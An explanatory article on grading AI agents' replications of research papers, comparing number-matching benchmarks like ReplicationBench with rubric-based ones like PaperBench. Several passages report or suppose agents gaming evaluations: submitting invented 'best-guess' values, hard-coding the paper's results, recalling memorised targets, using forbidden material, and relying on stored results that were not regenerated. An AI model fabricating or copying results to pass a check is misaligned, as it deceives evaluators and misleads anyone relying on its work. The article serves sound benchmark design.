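# Grading AI Replications of Research Papers by Their Final Results

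## What does it mean to grade a replication by its final result?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model uses the output to choose the next step, often for dozens or hundreds of rounds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare agents. A growing number of benchmarks take their tasks from published research. The agent receives a paper, sometimes with the original code or data, and tries to reproduce the paper's results.

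A person or program then has to decide whether the attempt succeeded. One way is to compare the numbers the agent submits with those in the paper. *ReplicationBench*, a benchmark of astrophysics papers (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), calls this end-result grading. The other way is to check the code and its execution as well as the results, using a rubric, which is a list of criteria specific to that paper. *PaperBench*, OpenAI's benchmark of machine-learning papers (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), uses this second method.

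A published paper makes a convenient test because the work is realistic and the answer is already known. Ye and colleagues also expect that an agent able to replicate existing expert research will be more reliable in new research, though they state this as a belief, not a finding. Developers also have a safety reason for testing replication. Starace and colleagues propose PaperBench as a measure of autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and similar frameworks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are company policies that tie precautions to what a model can do. They argue that an agent able to replicate current machine-learning research unaided might go on to improve it, and that AI development could then advance faster than people can assess its risks.

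Tests of this kind now appear in the documents that accompany new models. The biology chapter of OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 includes results from ReproBAIT, a test in which agents rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A variant of GPT-5.6 scored 85%, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. The card also lists AI self-improvement among the risks OpenAI tracks and places GPT-5.6 below the "High" threshold for that risk. Replication scores are also being used to train agents. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used them as the reward for an agent called Faraday, so grading errors can lead the agent to learn the wrong things.

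### From the authors' code to the paper alone

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf et al., 2025) defines reproduction as running the original code and confirming that it gives the reported results, and replication as obtaining those results with new code written from the paper's description. Other papers use the terms differently. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) uses "reproduce" for both, while in the social and behavioural sciences "replication" often means testing a claim on new data, which is the sense *ReplicatorBench* (2026) adopts. For grading, the important distinction is how much of the original work the agent has when it starts.

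In CORE-Bench (Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the agent gets a paper's repository, reruns the code and reports the results. Recent models have effectively saturated this benchmark, according to Salunkhe and colleagues. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a similar test with the code and data behind social-science papers, in which Anthropic's Claude Code answered every Python task correctly. A matching number in such a test shows that the agent could get old software running, find the right script and read off the right output. It is weak evidence that the agent understood the method, because the code it was given already implemented the method. Some tasks in the social-science test had no number to match because restricted data or missing code made execution impossible, and the correct answer was to report that.

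Kim and colleagues tested tasks in the middle of the range. They took the repositories of four machine-learning papers, deleted between one and five functions at a time, and had agents write the missing code, run the experiments and report the results. An attempt passed if every result was within 5% of what the original code produced. The best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models were close to zero. The absolute figures are dated because the models are from early 2025, but a more lasting finding is that agents often did fairly well on a single missing function without access to the paper, presumably because the surrounding code shows what the function should do. Matching the results with one function missing can therefore reflect skill at completing code more than understanding of the research.

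The evaluations that provide the least give the agent only the paper and, usually, the data. They include PaperBench, ReplicationBench, and *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of social-science results. In that study, over 80% of the values the best model reproduced fell within the 95% confidence interval.

Salunkhe and colleagues cover most of this range in one benchmark of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They sorted the papers by what their authors had released and chose one target result for each. Where code, data and trained model weights were all available, the best agent obtained the result for 41% of the papers. The best rate was 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where it had to write the code. None of the four models tested was among the leading ones of the time. The groups contain different papers, so some of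 the decline may come from differences between the papers rather than from the missing code. The experiment by Kim and colleagues avoids this problem because they removed more and more from the same repositories, but it covers only four papers.

The same matching number thus supports different conclusions in these settings. When the agent runs the authors' code, the grader can largely take the method for granted. When the agent has built everything itself, any step may be wrong, and a grader who checks only the end result has no other evidence that the steps are correct. Falck and colleagues describe the choice between these settings as a trade-off between ease of evaluation and construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

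### Counting stars

One of the easiest tasks in ReplicationBench illustrates the two kinds of grading. *Vertical waves in the solar neighbourhood in Gaia DR2* (Bennett and Bovy, 2018) uses data from the European Space Agency's Gaia mission to study wave-like disturbances in the disc of the Milky Way. For part of the analysis, Bennett and Bovy needed nearby stars with a reliable distance and a known radial velocity (the speed at which a star moves towards or away from the observer), and they found 864,268.

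The agent receives a table of Gaia stars and has to count the rows that meet four conditions:

1. The star's parallax is greater than zero. Parallax is the small shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth circles the Sun, and the distance is one divided by the parallax.
2. The parallax is more than five times its measurement error.
3. The table contains a radial velocity for the star.
4. The star lies within 250 parsecs (about 815 light years) of the Sun, measured along the plane of the Galaxy. With the parallax *p* in thousandths of an arcsecond and the star's angle *b* above or below that plane, the condition is (1/*p*) × cos *b* ≤ 0.25.

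Ye and colleagues give the task a difficulty rating of 1 on a nine-point scale, which means an expert could do it in a few minutes. The expected answer is 864,268.

An end-result grader only checks whether the submitted count agrees with 864,268, within whatever margin the task allows. A rubric for the same task might have four lines, one for each filter, and a grader using it would have to look for each filter in the agent's script. On most attempts the two graders would agree. For example, if the agent uses the straight-line distance to each star instead of the distance along the plane, it counts the stars in a sphere instead of those in a tall cylinder around that sphere, and its total is too low. The rubric grader finds the error in the fourth filter, and the end-result grader rejects the total without having to locate the error.

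Suppose the agent leaves out the first condition. The count does not change, because measurement errors are positive and a parallax more than five times its error must therefore be positive too. Bennett and Bovy's own query for this sample also omits the condition. A grader that applies the rubric literally would mark the filter as missing and deduct credit, even though the omission does not affect the result. The end-result grader would pass the attempt.

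In the opposite case, an agent submits 864,268 even though its script crashed. The figure was published in 2018, so a model may have seen it in training. Ye and colleagues remove the target values from the copy of the paper that the agent reads, but they cannot remove anything the model memorized. The rubric grader would find no working filters and give no credit, while the end-result grader would record a success.

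### Two ways of being wrong

Whether the number matches and whether the method was sound are separate matters, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Sound method | Faulty method, or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Number matches** | Successful replication, rightly passed | Lucky match |
| **Number does not match** | False failure | Failed replication, rightly failed |

A program that only compares numbers can tell the rows of this table apart but not the columns. A lucky match is a number that agrees with the published one even though the agent carried out the method incorrectly. "Lucky" is used loosely here, since the agent may have remembered the value, copied it, guessed it, or made an error too small to affect the match. A false failure is a sound attempt that the grader marks wrong because its number differs from the published one.

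False failures can have simple causes. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* informally inspected large mismatches and traced most of them to units: the original authors had reported dollars, the dataset was in cents, and the comparison system did not allow for the difference. Gaps in a paper can also cause false failures, because a careful agent that fills a gap with a reasonable choice may still get a different number. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long-running effort in which human researchers attempted 255 papers without the authors' code and reproduced 162. They point to studies that attribute such shortfalls to missing code, missing data and unstated experimental details.

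Grading by final result can fail sound attempts, which lowers a benchmark's average score, and pass unsound ones, which raises it, so the two errors can cancel out in the average and go unnoticed. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts use a sound method. If 18 of those match the paper's result and 4 of the other 80 match by luck, the score is 22%, close to the true rate of 20%. That may be good enough for ranking agents, but anyone who wants to rely on a particular attempt, or reward an agent for it in training, can't tell from the result which 4 of the 22 passes are undeserved.

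The columns are also less clearly separated than the rows, because most papers allow more than one reasonable implementation and somebody has to decide which departures count as faults. Salunkhe and colleagues let the agent reach the target by any faithful route. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid. A rubric therefore has its own errors, as the redundant parallax filter shows, and is an imperfect standard for measuring the errors of end-result grading.

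### Why the benchmark builders disagree

Ye and colleagues graded end results rather than using human-written rubrics, mainly to make tasks less expensive to create and score. They also wanted a grade that did not depend on the subjective judgement of an expert or a language model. Starace and colleagues used rubrics despite the expense because, in their words, the output of their agents "cannot be programmatically graded".

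This disagreement comes partly from differences in what is being graded. Ye and colleagues selected papers with several numerical findings, and their agents enter numbers into a form fixed in advance. In PaperBench, the agent submits a whole code repository, organized largely as it chooses, and the result to be confirmed is often a pattern. For example, one criterion is whether removing a single term from a forecasting method lowers the average score for every model, dataset and training set-up. Checking this requires comparing many scores, which a program would first have to find in the agent's files.

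The two groups agree more on the principle than their methods suggest. Starace and colleagues write that a rubric could consist of result criteria alone, "since matching results replicates the paper by definition". They added criteria for code and execution so that an agent could earn partial credit for progress toward a result. They also rerun each submission on a fresh machine before grading, which helps them distinguish results the code generates from results the agent typed in.

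Falck and colleagues reject this definition. They remove a figure from a paper and have agents try to recreate it, but they hold that even a perfect copy of the original plot would not be enough for a successful replication, which should also show good experimental design and faithfulness to the paper. This position is hard to avoid in their set-up, because an agent has only 60 minutes and a fraction of one graphics processor. It often has to run a smaller version of the experiment, which may not produce the published values even if it is faithful to the paper.

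To study how agents behave, Ye and colleagues had the papers' authors and other experts read the records of individual attempts, as well as checking the numbers. In early runs, these readers occasionally caught agents submitting invented "best-guess" values. A guess that was close enough would have passed a numerical comparison.

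## How are an agent's numbers compared with the published ones?

In ReplicationBench, people make most of the grading decisions before any agent starts work. Ye and colleagues put out a call for papers in several astrophysics research communities and also approached authors directly. They accepted 20 peer-reviewed papers, each with several numerical findings and at least one author willing to help. The main results had to be computable in less than six hours on a workstation with four processor cores and one graphics card. If a small part of a paper needed more computation, such as a large simulation, its authors supplied the intermediate data and the tasks started from there.

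Each paper's authors then helped break it into tasks, and in most cases one of them wrote the tasks. There are 111 tasks, between two and ten per paper. About a third involve summary statistics or direct measurements, like the star count from the Gaia data. The hardest would take an expert several weeks. In one of these, the agent has to write the force calculation used by Abacus, a program that simulates how matter clusters under gravity, and compare its forces with a high-precision reference. The expected answer is a single number, a median error of 0.000011.

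The agent receives the data, a list of tasks, and the paper with the target values removed. It has up to six hours and five million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It submits its answers in a form with a fixed slot for each number. The instructions tell it not to round, and to enter "None" for anything it could not compute.

The grading itself is simple arithmetic. Let *x*ᵢ be a number the agent submits, *v*ᵢ the published value, and *τ*ᵢ the tolerance for that value. The agent passes the task only if

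|*x*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ| ≤ *τ*ᵢ for every value *i*.

*ResearchBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a 22-paper forerunner of ReplicationBench, gives no partial credit within a task. The score for a paper is the share of its tasks that the agent passes, and the benchmark score is the average over papers. A task therefore counts for more when its paper has fewer tasks. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points of the overall score in a paper with two tasks, and half a point in a paper with ten.

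The authors set the tolerances to allow for differences between equally correct implementations, such as those caused by random sampling and numerical effects. They know better than anyone which steps are sensitive to small changes. But they still have to judge how other people's correct code would behave, and they may have seen only one version of the analysis.

### Nine numbers at once

One task comes from *Cover Your Basis*, a 2023 paper by Edelman, Farr and Doctor about pairs of black holes that merge. It belongs to an extension, ReplicationBench-Plus, for which a language model drafted the tasks and tolerances and experts reviewed them. The agent starts with samples from a statistical model of the black-hole population. From these it works out how the rate of mergers depends on the mass of the heavier black hole in each pair. The resulting curve has three peaks. For each one, the agent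 reports the median estimate of its location and the two ends of a 90% credible interval, which is the range that contains the location with 90% probability according to the model. These are the nine expected numbers, in multiples of the Sun's mass:

| Peak | Median | Upper end | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.9 | 10.57 | 9.42 |
| Second | 19.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| Third | 33.0 | 35.1 | 30.0 |

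The order of the columns can also matter. The expected answer lists the upper end first, but the printed instructions, which may be a shortened version, mention the 5th percentile before the 95th. An agent that followed the order in the instructions would put six of the nine numbers in the wrong slots and fail unless the tolerances were very wide.

If the agent has a 90% chance of matching each of the nine numbers, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of matching all nine and passing the task is 0.9⁹, or 39%. If the chance per number is 30%, its chance of passing is 0.3⁹, or about 2 in 100,000.

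Here, 90% represents a sound attempt and 30% a faulty one. The table compares three possible rules, and ReplicationBench uses the second for this task.

| Rule | Sound attempts that pass | Faulty attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One number, which must match | 90% | 30% |
| Nine numbers, all of which must match | 39% | 0.002% |
| Nine numbers, at least eight of which must match | 77% | 0.04% |

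Requiring all nine numbers to match almost eliminates lucky passes, but it fails most sound attempts. A pass on all nine multiplies the odds that the attempt was sound by almost 20,000, whereas a pass on a single number only triples them. A failure on the nine-number task is weak evidence of a faulty method, because it divides those odds by only 1.6, compared with seven for a single number. Allowing one miss would double the pass rate for sound attempts and still pass only about 4 in 10,000 faulty ones.

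These figures exaggerate both effects, because real values are correlated. All nine numbers come from the same curve, so an agent will probably get most of them right if it constructs the curve correctly and most of them wrong if it starts from the wrong samples. Suppose 80% of runs get the curve right and then match each number 99% of the time, while the other 20% get it wrong and match each number 54% of the time. The average chance per number is still 90%, but the agent passes the task 73% of the time instead of 39%. Correlation also makes faulty attempts more likely to pass, since an error small enough to leave one number within its tolerance may leave the others within theirs.

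The width of the tolerance involves the same trade-off. A wider margin accepts more sound attempts that differ slightly from the paper, but also more faulty ones. The paper's own uncertainty is usually too wide a margin. The credible interval for the first peak, from 9.42 to 10.57, reflects how much uncertainty the astronomical data leave, and two people who analyse the same samples should agree much more closely than that. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* used whether a value fell within a 95% confidence interval as one measure of success. That measure calls for the same caution, because the agents worked from the original data and so faced none of the sampling uncertainty that a confidence interval describes.

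A tolerance also doesn't help if the published value is wrong. *ResearchBench* (Ye and colleagues) lists as a limitation that the reproducibility of the original papers had not been verified. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by using 48 papers whose results people had already reproduced.

### Setting the margin by running the code

A benchmark builder who has working code can measure some of the variation instead of asking an author to estimate it. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) did this for 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The papers came from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code and data in packages that other people can run. Each paper has one to eight questions about its code's output, such as a model's accuracy or the label on an axis. To pass, the agent has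 to answer every question about a paper correctly.

Each paper appears at three difficulty levels, with the same questions at each. At the easy level, the agent gets the output of a completed run and only has to find the answers. At the medium level, it gets a Dockerfile, which lists the steps for building the right software environment, and instructions for running the code. At the hard level, it gets only the README file that came with the code, and must install the software and work out the right command itself.

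The correct answer in CORE-Bench is the number the code produces, whether or not the paper reports the same one. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand, and they accept a number from the agent if it falls within a 95% prediction interval based on those runs. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the next result from the same process. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, give the calculation as code. For *n* runs with mean *m* and sample standard deviation *s*, the interval is

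*m* ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*).

Here *t* is a multiplier from Student's *t* distribution. It is larger when there are fewer runs, because the standard deviation is then less certain. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for random variation in the new run, and the 1/*n* accounts for uncertainty about the mean.

With three runs, *t* is 4.30 and the square root is 1.155, so the interval extends about five sample standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the code gives accuracies of 80%, 81% and 82%, the standard deviation is one point and the grader accepts anything from about 76% to 86%. An agent that reports 77% passes, although that is three points below the lowest run. More runs would narrow the margin to about 3.0 standard deviations with five runs and 2.4 with ten.

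The width also depends on luck, because three runs may happen to fall close together or far apart, and the grader can't tell which has happened. If the results follow a normal distribution, the margin on each side will be between 1.1 and 8.6 times the true standard deviation nine times in ten. The 95% figure is right on average over many sets of three runs, but the interval for any particular question may be much too strict or too lenient.

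The method doesn't work for very noisy results, so Siegel and colleagues included only papers whose results varied little between runs. They rejected one package whose code gave a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. The standard deviation of those two numbers is 0.25. If a third run had left it unchanged, the interval would have extended almost 1.3 on either side of the mean, and any probability from 0 to 1 would have passed.

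Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary from run to run. When all three runs give the same number, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so the agent has to match that number exactly. A correct replication can still fail this test, because a different computer or software version can change the last few digits, and the same result may appear rounded in a figure and unrounded in a text file. Nadgir and colleagues therefore widened the interval slightly at both ends in a corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1. They also accept an unrounded answer where the stored one is rounded.

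Nadgir and colleagues used a two-step procedure in a separate study of people reproducing papers with and without AI help. The participant first rounds the result to the same number of decimal places as the paper and compares it with the published one. If they differ, the participant runs the code twice more and calculates a prediction interval from the three results. This saves time when the first result matches, but more erratic results produce a wider interval, which is a drawback if they come from a mistake.

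Repeated runs show how much one program's results vary, but not how much the results of two correct programs might differ. The tolerances in ReplicationBench are meant to allow for that difference. It hardly matters when the agent uses the original code, but some agents in the tests by Nadgir and colleagues gave up on that code and rewrote it. On 26 papers where some attempts repaired the code and others rewrote it, 96% of the repairs gave the right answers, compared with 68% of the rewrites. The numbers alone do not show how many of the failed rewrites contained mistakes and how many were reasonable versions that gave slightly different results.

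### Matching results as more code disappears

AutoExperiment, the benchmark in which Kim and colleagues delete functions from working repositories, uses a relative margin of 5% for every result. The benchmark builder doesn't have to set a tolerance for each value, but the same percentage can be strict for one quantity and lax for another. A 5% margin would accept any count from about 821,000 to 907,000 for the 864,268 stars in the Gaia task, but would allow almost no deviation from a published value close to zero.

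Kim and colleagues chose papers that other researchers had already replicated and checked that the code gave the reported results. They removed 85 functions in total, in different combinations. The agent sees the paper without its numerical results and gets the command that runs the experiments. It can organize its code in any way that works, because the grader checks only the submitted numbers.

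Some of the original experiments take too long to repeat hundreds of times, so Kim and colleagues shortened them, for example by training a model for fewer steps. The target is then the output of the shortened run. They checked this on 92 attempts that they also graded with the full experiments. About 96% of the attempts that passed the short version also passed the full one, and about 95% of those that passed the full version also passed the short one. Shortening also prevents an agent from recalling the target from the paper, because the shortened result never appeared there.

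The best model's pass rate falls from 36.5% with one function missing to 9.6% with two. A large part of this fall follows from the grading rule, though Kim and colleagues see it as evidence that the work becomes much harder as it approaches full replication. If an agent gets each function right 36.5% of the time, independently of the others, it will get two right 13% of the time and five right less than 1% of the time. The observed 9.6% is only slightly lower than 13%.

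The number of results that must match also grows, from an average of about six with one function missing to almost twelve with five missing. As with the black-hole peaks, more numbers mean more chances to fail, although results from the same code are likely to be right or wrong together. The scores therefore show that agents often fail to complete everything correctly, but they are weaker evidence that each function becomes harder when others are missing.

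Comparing runs with and without the paper gives clearer evidence that the task itself changes as more functions are missing. With one function missing, an agent running on GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the time with the paper and 34.1% without it. With four missing, the agent without the paper failed completely.

### Exact values and claims about direction

Many scientific findings are not single numbers. A paper may conclude, for example, that removing a component from a model lowers its score. One target in the human study by Nadgir and colleagues was the number of conversations in a training dataset, 8,438. Another was whether people who identify as both White and Black are more conservative or more liberal than Black people in their views of the police.

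Suppose a paper reports that removing component X lowers accuracy by 2.1 points, and a replication finds a drop of 1.4. The replication fails if the tolerance is half a point, but passes if the grader only checks the direction of the change. The looser test may better fit what the paper was meant to establish, particularly when the agent has to use a smaller model or less data than the original experiment.

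The disadvantage is that a direction is easy to guess. A coin toss gets it right half the time, and someone who has read the paper can do better, because authors who introduce a component have usually found that it helps. Checking several claims reduces the problem only if they are hard to predict from one another. Ten independent coin tosses would all be right about once in 1,000 attempts, but if all ten claims are that a new method improves performance, one obvious guess could get them all right.

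Sound attempts can also get the direction wrong if the effect is small. Suppose the true drop in accuracy equals the standard deviation across runs. Comparing one run with X and one without it would show the wrong direction about 24% of the time, even if the code were perfect. Several runs of each version would make the comparison more reliable. Some papers make the stronger claim that the difference is statistically significant, as in one of Nadgir and colleagues' targets. A replication then has to find a sufficiently clear difference in the right direction.

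In CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues mixed different types of question. An agent may have to name the group with the highest median or report the label of a line, but they aimed to include in every task at least one question that could not be answered by guessing, such as one asking for an open-ended number. An agent must answer every question correctly to pass a task, so a lucky guess about a direction or a label is not enough. A benchmark of replications could also combine questions, by checking the direction of the main finding along with a few intermediate numbers, such as sample sizes, that any faithful version of the analysis should reproduce.

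### What agents scored on ReplicationBench

In late 2025, Ye and colleagues reported scores for seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 22%, and o4-mini scored lowest, at 14%. Weighting the tasks by difficulty reduced the best score to 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 88% of the tasks, so most of its failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones. Its median run took 40 minutes of the six hours allowed.

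Taking the best of several attempts raised its score to 39%, so the model could obtain many results that it did not obtain reliably. But choosing the best attempt requires the published values, which a researcher would not have for a result that nobody had checked. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap in AutoExperiment, where GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 35.3% with one attempt to 48.2% with the best of five. When the models had to choose among their own attempts, they recovered only part of that gain.

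The ReplicationBench scores are now mainly of historical interest, because all seven models date from 2025 and agents have improved quickly since then. On the hard level of CORE-Bench, the best agent scored 21% in 2024. In 2026, Nadgir and colleagues reported 100% for the best agent on the corrected version, and 97% for the next four. CORE-Bench tasks are much easier because the agent has the authors' code, so this improvement does not show how much ReplicationBench scores would have risen.

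The software around a model can also change its score a great deal. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 95% on CORE-Bench v1.1 in OpenAI's Codex tool and 51% in an older program, CORE-Agent. Ye and colleagues used one simple set-up for all their models and note that other tools might have produced better results. Their benchmark also has a 90-task version for Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations. Scores on that version are not directly comparable with the original 22%, which came from 111 tasks.

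## What does a human-written rubric check that a final number does not?

PaperBench consists of 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning selected for talks or "spotlights". To find them, Starace and colleagues screened out papers whose experiments needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They then approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. Two research engineers drafted the rubric for each paper, and one of the paper's authors corrected the draft, often over several rounds. Where the paper was unclear, the author's clarifications went into an addendum that the agent also receives.

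The agent doesn't see the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper which experiments matter. It must write all the code itself, including a script that runs the whole replication. It may browse the internet but may not look at the original code, and Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of their 646 runs for using forbidden material. Once the agent has finished, the evaluators copy its files to a fresh machine, run the script there, and keep the log and any files the script produces. Grading starts after this second run, which is the only one that counts as evidence that the agent obtained a result.

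### How the tree becomes a score

Each rubric is a tree. The root criterion is that the agent has replicated the paper, and the branches divide that into contributions, experiments and components. The leaves are single criteria that an attempt either passes or fails. Starace and colleagues kept dividing until an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 leaves across all the rubrics.

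Every node has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its siblings, regardless of how hard it is to achieve. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and a parent gets the weighted average of its children:

parent score = (sum of weight × score over its children) ÷ (sum of the children's weights).

The score at the root is the replication score for that paper, and the benchmark score is the average over the 20 papers.

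Take an invented paper which reports that a new training method beats an old one by two points. A very small rubric for it might look like this:

| Branch and its weight | Leaf and its weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Data (1) | The code splits the dataset as described (1) | 17% |
| Method (2) | The code uses the paper's loss function (2) | 22% |
| Method (2) | The learning rate follows the paper's schedule (1) | 11% |
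| Experiment (3) | The training runs for both methods finish (1) | 17% |
| Experiment (3) | The new method wins by about two points (2) | 33% |

Suppose one agent gets the schedule wrong, completes the training runs and finds no improvement. It scores 56%. A second agent does everything correctly but also finds no improvement, because random variation between runs hid it. It scores 67%. A third agent runs no experiment and submits a script that writes out the paper's table of results. If the judge accepts that table as a match, this agent scores 33%.

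A program that checked only the two-point difference would fail the first two agents and pass the third. The rubric ranks them more sensibly, but the third agent still gets a third of the credit for a fabricated result, because the score is an average and failing one leaf doesn't cancel the credit earned on another. Starace and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their rubrics, which list method criteria before the results that depend on them but don't specify which criteria each result requires.

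The scores also depend on the weights. If the rubric's author had given the experiment branch a weight of 1 instead of 3, the same three attempts would have scored 67%, 83% and 17%.

### What the judge sees

A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues use a language model, called an LLM judge, to check whether an attempt meets a criterion. The judge grades one leaf of the rubric at a time, and the files it is given depend on the type of leaf.

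| Leaf type | Question | Evidence, besides the documentation and the main script | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the source code contain a correct implementation? | Source code | 3,674 |
| Execution | Did running the script carry out this step? | Source code, log of the second run | 4,076 |
| Result match | Does the outcome agree with the paper? | Log and output files of the second run | 566 |

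Result matches make up only 6.8% of the leaves. The share varies by paper, from 1.1% (22 of 1,963) for one on training neural networks to solve physics equations, to 41.3% (71 of 172) for one on image generators. These percentages count every leaf equally, but a leaf near the top of a tree can weigh far more than one near the bottom.

PaperBench's published scores allow a rough estimate of the rubric weights. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 35.4% of the credit for code development, 1.8% for execution and 0.7% for results, and its overall score was 21.0%. If the weights were similar from paper to paper, code development would make up nearly 60% of the total. The scores of OpenAI's o1 in another set-up imply a little over half. A PaperBench score from 2025 therefore mostly measures whether the code looked right to the judge.

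The judge grades a result match without access to the source code. The second run on a fresh machine doesn't rule out fabricated results, because a program with the published numbers written into it would produce them again. The agent has those numbers because PaperBench leaves them in the paper. The other two leaf types are the main protection against this, because their judge has access to the source code and can check whether it contains an experiment.

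A rubric can also expose a departure from the paper that doesn't change the result, and departures are common. In *SA-Bench*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) divided 30 machine-learning papers into 1,491 specific claims about the implementation, such as a parameter value or the order of two steps. They had agents write code for each paper and checked it against the claims without running it. The best combination of model and agent software averaged 0.30 out of 1. Agents did best on single numerical values and worst on experimental protocol, which includes choosing the right datasets and comparison methods. Hu and colleagues avoided grading end results because random seeds, software versions and computing budgets also affect them. But checking code without running it can't show which departures would have changed the paper's conclusions.

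### Does matching the results replicate a paper "by definition"?

Starace and colleagues say a rubric that checks only whether results match would be enough in principle. They also considered a rubric that checks only the code, since correct code would run and give the expected results, but rejected it because nobody can reliably tell whether code is correct without running it.

The claim about result matches follows from their definition of success, which is that a submission replicates a paper if its script reproduces the paper's empirical results. The claim is most convincing when an agent has to match many varied results, such as the nine black-hole values in ReplicationBench, because these are hard to match by luck.

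However, that reasoning assumes that the agent got the numbers by doing the experiment. An agent that can read the published values can copy all of them as easily as one. The definition must therefore also require at least that the results come from a computation on the data, and someone has to check this in the code or the record of the run. Even a real computation can contain a mistake that doesn't affect the reported results. Whether such an attempt counts as a replication depends on the purpose of the test. Someone testing only whether a finding is robust may not mind the mistake, but someone who plans to reuse the agent's code on new data should.

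Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) reject this definition in *PaperBenchX*. The benchmark extends the PaperBench approach to 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. Experts wrote the rubrics, and the evaluators rerun every submission from scratch. The criteria cover modelling (whether the agent set up the right physical system), execution, and validation (whether the regenerated evidence supports the paper's claim). Wu and colleagues argue that agreement in the final output is insufficient because it can't distinguish between kinds of failure. On a task about a component that couples light into a chip, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received full credit for execution but 42% for validation. In other cases, agents relied on stored results that the evaluators could not regenerate.

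The first example shows that a rubric helps diagnose a failure, but not that end-result grading would have passed the attempt. A result that fails to support the paper's claim would probably fail a numerical comparison too. The stored results are better evidence for their position, because a grader who compared only the submitted numbers could have accepted them. However, a clean second run can catch that problem without a detailed rubric.

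Their data also support Starace and colleagues' view that checking only the method is no substitute for checking the result. Of 930 attempts, 304 earned at least 80% for both modelling and execution, but only 53 of those scored above 90% overall, the threshold for a full reproduction. The high threshold explains some of this drop, but the 304 also averaged only 58% for validation. Some probably contained errors that the method criteria had missed, and others may have been sound attempts whose results fell outside the tolerance or lacked the required evidence.

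### Can easier tasks provide partial credit instead?

Starace and colleagues had a practical reason to give partial credit for code and execution leaves. They tested six models in several set-ups, and none earned more than 1.4% of the credit for result matches, with most earning less than 0.5%. A rubric with only result-match leaves would have given nearly every agent a score near zero, with little difference between them.

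But a benchmark can also give partial credit by asking for easier results. In ReplicationBench, an agent that correctly counts the stars in a sample earns credit for the count even if it fails at the harder analysis that follows. The seven models tested on it scored between 14% and 22%, which shows that grading end results can produce a usable range of scores if the tasks vary enough in difficulty. Those models were newer than most of the ones tested in PaperBench, so comparing scores from the two benchmarks doesn't show which design separates agents better.

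This works best when a paper contains useful intermediate numbers. An astrophysics paper may report how many stars remain after each filter, while a machine-learning paper may describe its method and then report only the trained model's accuracy. The benchmark builders could run the original code to get intermediate values, such as the output of one function on a fixed input, but Starace and colleagues found that the original code for the papers they used was often incomplete or contained bugs.

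Asking for intermediate results also makes the test easier, perhaps undesirably, because the questions tell the agent which steps to take. In PaperBench, deciding what to do is part of the task. Each intermediate task is also graded all-or-nothing, so an agent that implements a loss function correctly but loads the data incorrectly gets no credit for the loss function unless the benchmark tests that function separately.

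On the other hand, credit for code may be a poor measure of progress towards a result. In one set-up, o1 earned 43.3% of the credit for code development and none for results. Human experts with far more time earned 72.4% for code and only 8.9% for results. Starace and colleagues released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the second run and grades only the code development leaves. For o1, scores on this variant and on the full benchmark had a correlation of 0.48, which is low for two measures that share more than half their weight. Differences in the code-only score accounted for about 23% of the variation in the full score.

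Partial credit is a weak reason to grade code. Where intermediate values exist, graders can reward progress with less effort by setting a series of smaller numerical tasks, and each correct answer shows that some part of the analysis worked. Code criteria are more useful for checking whether the agent used the required method.

### How reliable is the judge?

In a test called JudgeEval, Starace and colleagues had people grade attempts at five papers and compared their judge's decisions with the human grades. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of leaves deserving a pass that it passed. The maximum is 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The judge they chose, which runs on OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.83.

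The judge scored 0.94 on result matches, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code development. It was most reliable at checking results, which end-result grading also does, and least reliable at checking method, which is the main reason to have a rubric. One possible cause is that the judge may never open the file that contains the relevant code. When a submission is too long for the model to read at once, the judge ranks the files by relevance from their names alone and reads only the top ones.

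Judges have improved since then. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 decisions that people had also made. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, covers research reports and records of coding agents at work. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the output met and its accuracy on criteria that the output did not meet.

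| | Best judge | Balanced accuracy | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Coding records | GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 90.5% |

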